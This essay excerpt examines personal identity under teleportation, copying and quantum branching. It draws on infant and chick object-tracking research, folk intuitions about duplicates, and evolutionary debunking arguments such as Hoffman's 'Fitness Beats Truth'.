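Alice's measurement necessarily destroys the original state, since otherwise there would be two copies of it. Teleportation transfers only the state, not matter. Vedral recalls in *Only the soul gets teleported* that a journalist asked Asher Peres, one of the inventors of quantum teleportation, whether teleporting a human being would move the soul or only the body. "No, only the soul gets teleported," Peres answered, by which he meant the quantum state.

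A teletransporter that worked this way could never produce the Branch-Line Case, so nobody on Earth would have a competing claim to be the traveler. But an animalist would still say that one organism had died on Earth and another had come into existence on Mars.

### Whether a mind depends on its quantum state

Aaronson thinks the no-cloning theorem might matter for identity because copyable minds create so many puzzles. One is whether a traveler should agree to let someone painlessly shoot the original after a copy arrives on Mars. Another is whether destroying backup copies of yourself that you no longer need is murder, suicide or neither. If physics forbids copying a mind well enough to produce a second you, nobody has to answer these questions. Aaronson warns that the puzzles are only a reason to care whether minds can be copied, not evidence that they can't be.

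Aaronson also sketches how the theorem could apply. Some quantum states might have remained undisturbed since the start of the universe, so that nobody could know even the probabilities of what they will do. If chaotic processes in the brain amplified these states until they affected whether a neuron fired, no machine could measure them well enough to predict a person's choices without destroying them. Aaronson is skeptical of this picture and regards it as an open scientific question. He does not think the brain is a quantum computer, and finds the evidence overwhelming that it stores and processes information classically.

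Decoherence is the usual reason for that belief. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions of a neuron firing and not firing last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while firing takes about a thousandth of a second. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *What are the actual arguments in favor of computationalism*, concludes from this result that a classical copying machine would preserve identity. The result supports a weaker conclusion, that a copy could think and behave like the original without matching its quantum state.

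A simpler reason to doubt that identity depends on the exact quantum state is that heat alone radically changes a brain's state in far less than a second, and people survive that. A copy that differed from you no more than you differ from yourself a second ago would violate no law of physics, and it would still raise all of Aaronson's puzzles.

Some writers tie the person to a more stable quantum system. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) bases identity on entangled particles in the brain, whose state neither a teletransporter nor a division could duplicate. Such a system would solve the problem if it existed, but it would have to withstand the conditions that make Tegmark's superpositions so brief. Another difficulty, according to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), is that anyone who tries out several calculations on the same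 information has to copy it first, and the no-cloning theorem prevents a purely quantum agent from copying arbitrary states.

Even a quantum brain might be copyable. According to Gidney (2016), information that affects behavior has to interact with something, and an observer who controlled those interactions might gradually learn enough to duplicate the brain. A constant supply of new unknown states from outside, such as entanglement with other brains, could keep the observer from ever finishing.

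### Branching worlds

According to many-worlds theory, something like copying happens all the time. Suppose that someone measures a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The result is

a|0⟩|observer sees 0⟩ + b|1⟩|observer sees 1⟩,

which has the same form as the output of the failed cloning machine. Both observers remember the same past, and neither notices anything strange. Unlike the copies in two rooms, they can't meet, and they don't double the amount of matter in the world. Their branches also have weights, |a|² and |b|², which need not be equal. A copying machine provides no such weights.

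The puzzle about identity is nevertheless the same, and Saunders and Wallace apply Lewis's solution to it, as *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) explains. If two observers share a body until the measurement, each can be uncertain which of them he is, and this would explain why people who know that both results will occur still speak of probability. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) reports an objection by Paul Tappenden. Before the measurement, the observers have the same body, so neither can point to his own rather than the other's. That seems a serious problem, since the question "Which one am I?" requires "I" to pick out one of them. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes a more modest alternative, which allows this uncertainty only after the measurement and before the observer looks at the result.

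Branches can in principle merge again. Vedral imagines someone watching an atom that emits a photon in one branch but not in the other. An experimenter then reverses the whole process, leaving only one person, with no memory of either result. In practice, nobody could reverse every interaction between a human observer and the surroundings.

If many-worlds theory is true, either people constantly survive branching or nobody survives for long. This makes it easier to accept Parfit's claim that division is not as bad as death. It is little help in deciding whether a person survives the teletransporter, because in every branch a living body continues without interruption.

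### The case for the pattern view

Rob Bensinger defends the pattern view in his 2024 LessWrong essay "When Is a Mind Me?" He imagines a teleporter that sends you from a room on Earth to an identical room on a space station. Until you open the door, your brain goes through the same states whether or not the machine worked. He argues that nothing in the new brain marks it as new, and that no law of physics ends a point of view because its location suddenly changed. He thinks people who fear that teleporting would end them are picturing a ghost that watches the brain's experiences and gets left behind. In his view, an unusual causal link between the two brains could not end your stream of experience either, because the link lies outside the brain and changes nothing inside it. If the machine makes two copies, he thinks you should anticipate both sets of experiences, although nobody will have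 them both at once.

Bensinger is right that no physical law implies that a point of view ends in a teleporter, but none implies that it continues from Earth to the station either. The laws describe particles and fields, so both sides can agree about what every particle does and still disagree about whether the point of view continues.

Some critics accept that people are entirely physical and still reject his conclusion. A brain's continued existence is as physical as its state at a moment, so believing in it doesn't require believing in a nonphysical soul. If you are your brain, a machine that destroys your brain destroys you. Bensinger would answer that causal history makes no difference to what anyone experiences. That is true of the person on the station, who feels exactly as you would have felt. But a perfect copy of a stolen painting also gives museum visitors the same experience as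 the original did, without being the original.

The pattern view needs even more support if the pattern is to run on a computer. Physicalism, the view that everything about a mind depends on physical facts, implies that an atom-for-atom replica would have experiences like yours, but not that a computer would have any, even if it performed all of your brain's computations. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, thinks that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so one can reject uploading without believing in anything supernatural. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argues that those who hope to move into a computer are the ones who treat the mind dualistically, as a thing that could leave the body.

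The computer might also simplify the simulation as it ran by replacing groups of simulated neurons with shorter programs that gave the same outputs. Nobody knows how far this could go before the upload stopped having experiences but still talked about them.

### Fact or choice

Bensinger insists that he is not arguing about words, because "What will I see next?" is a question about what will happen. It usually is for a single brain in a single body, but the question is harder to settle if a machine will copy you tonight. Bensinger says you should anticipate both the original's experiences and the copy's. The contributor who relied on Tegmark's result would expect an equal chance of waking up as either one, and an animalist would expect to wake up as the original. All three would predict that two people will wake up tomorrow and remember having been you, so nothing either person reports could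 show who was right.

Betting seems to offer a test of whether a perfect copy is the same person. In a puzzle that Aaronson adapts from Nick Bostrom, an experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious. If it lands tails, you wake up alone in a white room. If it lands heads, a thousand copies of you wake up, each in a white room. In a second version, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. If you wake up in a white room, what is the chance that the coin landed heads?

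| Rule | All thousand rooms white | One room white, 999 blue |
|---|---|---|
| Give every possible awakening equal weight | 1000/1001 | 1/2 |
| Keep heads at 1/2 until you see the color | 1/2 | 1/1001 |

Many people want to answer 1/2 both times, which neither rule allows. But each rule matches an aim someone might have. Suppose everyone who wakes up in a white room may bet a dollar on heads at even odds. In the first version, heads makes a thousand people a dollar richer and tails makes one person a dollar poorer. If you want your successors to have as much as possible in total, you should bet on heads. If you care about how well they do on average, the bet is fair. The same two aims match the two rules in the second version. So people who agree about every physical fact can still disagree about how to bet, because they care about different things.

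Ordinary planning does not require an answer either. One of Bensinger's readers imagined a case in which you take a physics exam next week and your copy takes a chemistry exam. If you want good results on both, you should study both subjects, regardless of which exam-taker turns out to be you.

So unless there are souls or some other further fact, whether to anticipate a replica's experiences as your own is a choice. You can still have good reasons for choosing one way or the other, such as how much of your memory and character the replica would inherit. But whether the replica will have any experiences is a matter of fact. Parfit thought many questions about identity were empty, yet he found it incredible that whether a wriggling insect was in pain or felt nothing could be merely a question of words. Someone deciding whether to move into a computer likewise needs to know whether the upload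 would feel anything, and they can't settle that by calling it "me".

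## Why minds track lasting objects, and whether that discredits them

Most people who imagine stepping into a teletransporter feel that whether they would wake up on Mars is a matter of fact, not choice. One proposed explanation is that natural selection favored animals that track lasting objects, and people mistake this useful habit for knowledge of the world. Psychologists have good evidence for the habit in infants who cannot yet talk and in newly hatched chicks. Whether the habit's evolutionary origin discredits it is a separate question.

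### Infants and hidden objects

Infants can't say what they believe, but they tend to look longer at things that are new to them. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, used this tendency to test four-month-olds. Each infant faced a small stage with two narrow screens 10 centimeters apart. Some infants saw a cylinder pass behind the left screen, cross the gap and pass behind the right screen. Others saw a cylinder go behind the left screen and, after a pause, a matching one come out from behind the right screen, but nothing appeared in the gap. Adults shown the second event say there are two cylinders, because a single one would have had to jump from one screen to the other.

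The experimenters repeated the event until the infants lost interest, then removed the screens and showed them one or two cylinders. In the first experiment, with eight infants in each group, those who had seen the cylinder cross the gap looked longer at two cylinders, and those who had seen an empty gap looked longer at one. The groups also differed in a second experiment, with 16 infants in each. Spelke and colleagues don't claim to know how many cylinders the infants thought there were, because in each experiment only one of the two groups differed reliably from infants who had seen neither event. But the infants clearly responded to whether the path was continuous. They showed no sign of expecting a hidden object to keep moving at the same speed.

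Xu and Carey tested whether older infants can also use an object's appearance to tell objects apart (*Infants' Metaphysics*, 1996). For example, a ball came out from one side of a wide screen and went back, and then a bottle did the same on the other side. An adult infers that two toys are behind the screen. The experimenters then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. Infants normally prefer looking at two toys, so the experimenters measured whether a missing toy would surprise them enough to overcome this preference.

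| Infants (16 of each age) | Looking time, one toy | Looking time, two toys | Infants who looked longer at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, normal preference | 6.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 12 |
| 10 months, after seeing the toys in turn | 6.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 13 |
| 12 months, normal preference | 8.1 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 12 |
| 12 months, after seeing the toys in turn | 8.7 seconds | 7.7 seconds | 4 |

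Only the 12-month-olds reacted to the missing toy. In another experiment, 10-month-olds also reacted if they had seen both toys together before the toys went behind the screen. Xu and Carey concluded that infants start with a general concept of an object and track objects by their paths, then acquire concepts of kinds such as ball and bottle around their first birthday, when they also begin to understand the words for them. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, found the same change between 10 and 12 months by letting infants reach into a box and seeing whether they kept searching after finding one toy.

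Later experiments suggest that younger infants who fail the test have no expectation about how many objects are behind the screen, rather than seeing a single thing that turns from a ball into a bottle. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments. When the screen came down to reveal no cup at all, 12-month-olds were surprised if they had seen the same cup on both sides, but not if they had seen two cups that differed only in their pattern.

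The change at 12 months isn't sharp either. Nine-month-olds pass if someone names each toy as it appears, and even four-month-olds pass if they have seen the two objects serve different functions. Lin and colleagues showed 14-month-olds two objects that differed only in appearance. The infants expected to see both if one had earlier rested on the other. "The one that was on top" is not a kind of thing, so infants may use categories as temporary tags rather than as beliefs about what an object really is.

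Psychologists still disagree about the source of these abilities. In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015) doubt that infants reason from innate knowledge and propose that young infants need several perceptual cues at once to see an object as lasting. *Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) argues that infants may learn about features without representing individual objects. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) suggests that some of what looks like infant knowledge may simply be the visual processing that adults also use.

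### The rules adults use

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed people ten identical shapes moving at random and asked them to track some of the shapes. People could follow up to five at once. Because the shapes looked alike, a target differed from the others only in its path since the start of the trial. Other researchers think the limit depends on how crowded the shapes are, not on a fixed number of mental trackers. People track just as well when the shapes pass behind barriers, but they do worse if the shapes shrink to nothing and then reappear.

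Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system keeps a temporary record, or "object file", for each thing it follows. In their experiments, a letter appeared briefly in each of two boxes. The boxes then moved, and one of the letters reappeared. People named it a few hundredths of a second faster when it was in its original box than when it was in the other one, so the visual system had apparently linked the letter to the box rather than to the place where it first appeared.

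Three of the rules behind this kind of tracking are easy to state, and each leads to mistakes in unusual cases.

| Rule | Ordinary use | Where it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous path | Appearances that one unbroken path could join belong to one thing | Two lamps that flash in turn look like one moving light |
| Cohesion | A thing keeps a single boundary | Adults and infants lose track of a thing that splits in two |
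| Kind | A thing changes only in ways normal for its kind | Someone who has never heard of metamorphosis counts a caterpillar and its butterfly as two animals |

The illusion with the lamps is called apparent motion. If one lamp is red and the other green, people see a single light that changes color on the way, so path and timing matter more than appearance in whether people see one object. Films rely on this illusion, including Russell's film of the man who seems to roll down a hill.

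The rule about kinds requires more knowledge than the other two. Xu and Carey point out that a plant may be much bigger the next time you see it and still be the same plant, but a chair that is much bigger is a different chair. It is also uncertain how closely what the visual system treats as an object matches what a philosopher would call one. Green (2018) argues in *What do object files pick out?* that people open object files for anything vision groups together, whether or not it is a solid, bounded body.

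Quantum particles are another unusual case. Someone told that one detector registered an electron and then a second detector did will naturally imagine a single electron traveling between them. Standard quantum theory provides no such path for two electrons that meet in a helium atom. We would expect a mind that tracks toys this way to feel that there must still be a fact about which electron came out, so the feeling by itself is poor evidence for such a fact.

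### Newborn chicks

A four-month-old infant has already seen many objects go out of sight and come back. Researchers raise newly hatched chicks in fully controlled surroundings to find out how much the expectation that hidden objects still exist depends on such experience. A chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees and tries to stay near it, so its movements show where it expects the object to be.

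Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 2011 on chicks raised with one small object. When the object was hidden and only one of two screens was tall or wide enough to conceal it, the chicks went to that screen. They did so even if they had never been able to touch or peck at the object.

In 2024 Justin Wood, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues described chicks raised in a virtual world where objects teleported while out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal disappearances, yet they behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were, just like chicks raised with normal objects. Some abilities depend more on experience. In 2016 Justin and Samantha Wood found that chicks learned to recognize an object from new angles if it had turned slowly in front of them, but not if it had turned quickly.

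These results show that a brain can expect objects to last without learning this from objects. They don't establish what is innate in people, because a bird that walks within hours of hatching may need more ready-made abilities than a human baby does. The chicks raised with teleporting objects are also a concrete example of the worry behind claim (c), since they kept an expectation that was false in the only world they had ever seen.

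### The same toy, ship or person

People follow objects and also care about having a particular one. In 2008 Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a conjuring trick in which a machine appeared to copy objects. Children were much less willing to accept a copy of a toy they were deeply attached to, such as one they slept with, than a copy of another favorite toy. Some wouldn't let the experimenters put the toy they were attached to in the machine. In a second experiment, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its apparent duplicate.

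In a later study with Nathalia Gjersoe, Hood and Bloom made it look as if they had copied a live hamster. Children were more likely to think that the second hamster shared the first one's physical properties, such as a marble in its stomach, than its memories, such as the child's name. So even before they hear about teletransporters, many children doubt that copying a body copies the mind.

Adults disagree about which of two later objects is the original. David Rose and colleagues put a version of the ship of Theseus to nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries, in 18 languages. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports that about half chose the ship with the old parts and half the ship with the new ones. Rose and colleagues concluded that people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights. The survey had no option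 for "both", so it doesn't show how many people would have counted both ships as the original.

An object's purpose also affects whether people think it has persisted. In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, Zeng and Rips (2025) told 58 students about objects that had broken in two, such as a tube that its owner used for pole jumping. The students rated from 1 to 5 how likely each piece was to be the original. A piece that could still do the original's job scored about one point higher on average, after allowing for its shape. Rose (2015) found a similar preference for things that keep their function and argued that the ordinary view of persistence rests on a "benighted view of nature", in which everything has a purpose. He thinks philosophers should ignore the ordinary view. That seems right for icebergs but less so for ships, because people build ships for a purpose.

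Judgments about persons can look inconsistent. Sara Weaver and John Turri told participants about a man called Derek, whom a machine copies and sends to two planets at once. On one planet, a man hugs Derek's wife, and on the other, a man hugs Derek's mother. About 70 percent said that Derek did both. If both men are Derek, they are the same man, because identity is transitive, yet they are on different planets. Weaver and Turri concluded that people don't think a person is limited to one place at a time.

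De Freitas and Rips tested whether people think this way. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had copied them. When the original was still alive and the story didn't describe the copy's point of view, 87 percent said they were only the original and 13 percent said they were both. More people identified with the copy if the scientists killed the original, or if the story described waking up as the copy. When the scientists revived the original, the share who said they were only the copy fell from 32 to 16 percent. This suggests that people often look for the best single candidate, as Nozick's theory predicts.

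But when the original disappeared and left two equally good successors, 62 percent said that both were Derek. When the question was a practical one, nearly as many, 57 percent, said that both men could get into bed with Derek's wife. In another experiment, only 26 percent of those who tried to imagine being in both places said they had imagined two consciousnesses at once. Most imagined a split screen, a superimposed scene or switching back and forth. De Freitas and Rips take this as evidence that people represent a person as a single individual, even when they answer "both".

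The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from cases with a surviving original. Someone who can't imagine two streams of experience at once may still believe there would be two, and the drop from 62 to 57 percent is small. But Weaver and Turri's results don't prove that people reject transitivity either. On the stage view, each man can truly say he was Derek, although neither is the other. On Lewis's view, there were two persons called Derek all along. Few participants will have had such theories in mind, but a consistent person could answer "both".

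Philosophers are no closer to agreement. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 35 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teletransporter that uses new matter, and 40 percent toward the view that the person dies. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question is unclear or that there is no fact of the matter.

Giving up the belief in a lasting self may not change how people feel about dying. In a 2018 paper, Shaun Nichols and colleagues compared Tibetan monks with lay Buddhists in Tibetan and Bhutanese communities, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most strongly that the self continues over time, so the researchers expected them to fear death least, but they feared it most. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. The monks were not long-term meditators,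 so the study doesn't test whether years of contemplative practice would reduce the fear. It also can't show that denying the self increases fear. But it suggests that the fear of death does not simply follow from a theory about the self.

### The debunking argument

Scholl (2007), in *Object persistence in philosophy and psychology*, observes that philosophers and psychologists keep returning to the same themes, such as continuous paths, changing properties and things that split. He suggests that how the visual system tracks objects may be a source of philosophers' intuitions about persistence. If so, those intuitions are only as reliable as that tracking. A defender of claim (c) can turn this into a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because we would hold it whether or not it were true.

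1. People believe in lasting objects, and care specially about their own future, because these attitudes helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. The attitudes would have helped just as much if nothing had ever been numerically identical with anything at another time.
3. So people would have these attitudes whether or not there was identity over time.
4. If people would believe something whether or not it was true, their believing it is no evidence that it is true.
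5. So these attitudes are no evidence of identity over time.

The studies of infants and chicks make it plausible that evolution shaped how people track objects. But they measure where an animal expects something to be, and nobody knows whether a four-month-old has any belief about numerical identity. People may acquire that belief later, through language or reflection, in which case its origin would be partly cultural.

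Cases like successive creation support the claim that the attitudes would have helped anyway. If a new, exactly similar lion replaced the old one at every moment, an antelope that expected the lion to come out from behind a bush would survive just as often as in a world with one lasting lion.

Even if all its premises are true, the debunking argument shows only that our attitudes aren't evidence for identity. Identity may still exist, and there may be other evidence for it. For example, the belief that a particular pebble has stayed on the windowsill doesn't rest only on instinct, because the light the pebble scatters carries many independent records of where it has been. The claim that identity is "not a feature of the world" follows only with the further premise that nothing else supports identity.

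Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* quotes a passage from *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit wrote that natural selection would favor concern for one's own future, because animals without it would be more likely to die before passing on their genes. He called this fact "neutral", because it neither supports nor undermines the claim that the concern is justified. He made one exception. The evolutionary explanation defeats the argument that the concern must be justified because everybody has it, since everybody would have it even if it weren't justified.

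Parfit's conclusion is more careful than claim (c), and better. An evolutionary explanation of why people fear fire doesn't make the fear unreasonable. Likewise, people may have good reasons to care about their future, such as the memories and plans that connect them to it, but the strength or universality of the feeling isn't one of those reasons.

Natural selection favors whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes, which also gives some reason to think that it does not favor preserving identity as such. In some species of aphid, which reproduce by cloning, sterile soldiers die defending their sisters, and this behavior evolved because the sisters carry the same genes. Human beings almost never meet a genetic copy of themselves, and each person is usually in the best position to protect their own body, so the same process gave us a strong concern for ourselves. That concern could have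 evolved even if there were no deep fact about which future person is you.

### Hoffman's stronger claim

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution discredits far more than personal identity. In *The Case Against Reality* (2019), he argues that natural selection tunes perception to fitness rather than truth. He compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A blue icon helps someone open a file, but the file itself is not blue. In Hoffman's view, space, time and physical objects are part of a similar interface and don't exist apart from it.

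A small example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose an animal drinks from pools with 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, and only the pools with 2 or 3 are healthy. The animal can see only two colors. If it sees red for 1 or 2 units and green for 3 or 4, its colors track the amount of salt, but each color includes one healthy pool and one unhealthy one, so color doesn't help it choose. If it sees green for 2 or 3 and red for 1 or 4, its colors track fitness, and it can always choose a healthy pool. Animals that see fitness will therefore outcompete animals that see the amount.

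Hoffman and his colleagues also proved a theorem, which they call "Fitness Beats Truth". If an animal has N possible perceptions, and one picks the payoffs and the probabilities of the world's states at random, the chance that a fitness-tuned strategy beats a truth-tuned one is at least

(N − 3) / (N − 1).

This is 78 percent for ten possible perceptions and 99.8 percent for a thousand.

Critics accept the mathematics but question how well it represents real animals. Payoffs in nature are not random. A slightly saltier pool usually has a slightly different effect on an animal, so knowing the salt level is more useful than it would be if every level had an unrelated payoff.

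A second problem is that animals have more than one goal. Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's result depends on animals that respond to a single cue. In 2022 Marlene Berke, Scholl and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which goals varied while the perceptual system stayed fixed, and accurate perception did better as the number of goals grew. To see why, suppose that after a long run the animal needs more salt, so the good pools are now those with 3 or 4 units.

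| Salt in the pool | Good at rest? | Good after a run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so an animal that can always choose well must distinguish all four amounts. It has become sensitive to how much salt there is by becoming sensitive to fitness for both goals.

Hoffman's argument also risks undermining itself. Biologists learned about evolution by studying fossils, animals and genes, which are physical objects. If those are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should trust conclusions drawn from them. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract logic of variation and selection, and that his argument does not challenge our grasp of logic and mathematics. But abstract logic can't establish that selection shaped our perception. His own models also contain a world whose states exist independently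 of the animal, and the fitness-tuned colors carry some information about that world, since green still indicates 2 or 3 units of salt.

Perception can still be inaccurate in some respects. Colors may well resemble desktop icons, and human eyes miss most of the electromagnetic spectrum. But the claim that perception includes useful simplifications is much easier to defend than the claim that there are no objects behind them.

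### Why tracking pays

The best reply to the debunking argument is that tracking objects helps an animal only if the world has stable, predictable patterns. Suppose a lion walks behind a bush. A minute later, the chance that it is still there is 0.9, while the chance of a lion behind any other given bush is 0.01. Running away lowers an antelope's fitness by 1 unit, and staying near a lion lowers it by 20 on average. Running from the lion's bush therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18 units, far more than the 1 unit lost by running. Running from any other bush prevents an expected loss of only 0.2 units, which is less than running loses. An antelope that remembers where the lion went will therefore do better than one that forgets.

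Tracking lasting objects helped our ancestors because what was behind a bush at one moment depended on what had gone there a moment earlier. If lions had come and gone at random, remembering that one had gone behind a bush would have been useless, because the chance of a lion being there would still have been 0.01.

However, the calculation gives the same result under successive creation. The debunking argument therefore succeeds if a lasting lion requires a haecceity, or some other sameness that makes no difference to what happens, because natural selection could not have made animals sensitive to it. The argument fails if a lion lasts because a certain pattern continues along a path, with each stage causing the next, since selection could make animals sensitive to such continuity. Most people who say that the lion behind the bush is the one they saw a minute ago have no view about haecceities,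 and what they say is true if the pattern has continued.

This is enough to defend our ordinary belief in pebbles, lions and ships, including our belief that they last, against the argument. It doesn't support endurance over perdurance or the stage view, because animals would have fared equally well under all three. It also doesn't settle which ship is Theseus's, because the habit of tracking objects evolved for cases in which form, matter and path all identify the same object.

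Persons are partly like lions, in that the tendency to treat tomorrow's person as oneself follows something real. Someone who stores food for the winter benefits because there will be a living body then whose condition depends on what they do now. Memories and skills also carry over, and other people reward or punish the body that helped or harmed them. Moore and Gottlieb suggest that a biological self of this kind may be all that a theory of rational behavior needs, provided it holds up in realistic lives. That seems right for decisions about savings or surgery.

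But many people hold a stronger belief about themselves, that a future person either is them or isn't, however much the two have in common, and that the answer is all that matters. Such a fact would have made no difference to how anyone's body or brain behaved, so no ancestor could have gained from detecting it. This belief may be a side effect of a mental system for tracking objects, which treats each thing as one individual even when a person's connections to the future come in degrees.

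Natural selection also could not have prepared anyone for the teletransporter. Our ancestors always kept the same body, the same brain, and a continuing chain of memories together, so a habit of tracking people by any one of these tracked all three. A strong feeling that the traveler survives, or dies, extends that habit to a case where it was never tested, so the feeling is weak evidence either way.

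A heuristic can thus track something real without revealing its ultimate nature. For objects, it tracks bounded patterns that follow continuous paths and whose present condition depends largely on their own recent past. For persons, it tracks a living body and the memory and character its brain preserves from day to day. Evolution did shape this habit, as claim (c) states, but the claim's conclusion that nothing in the world corresponds to the habit is wrong.
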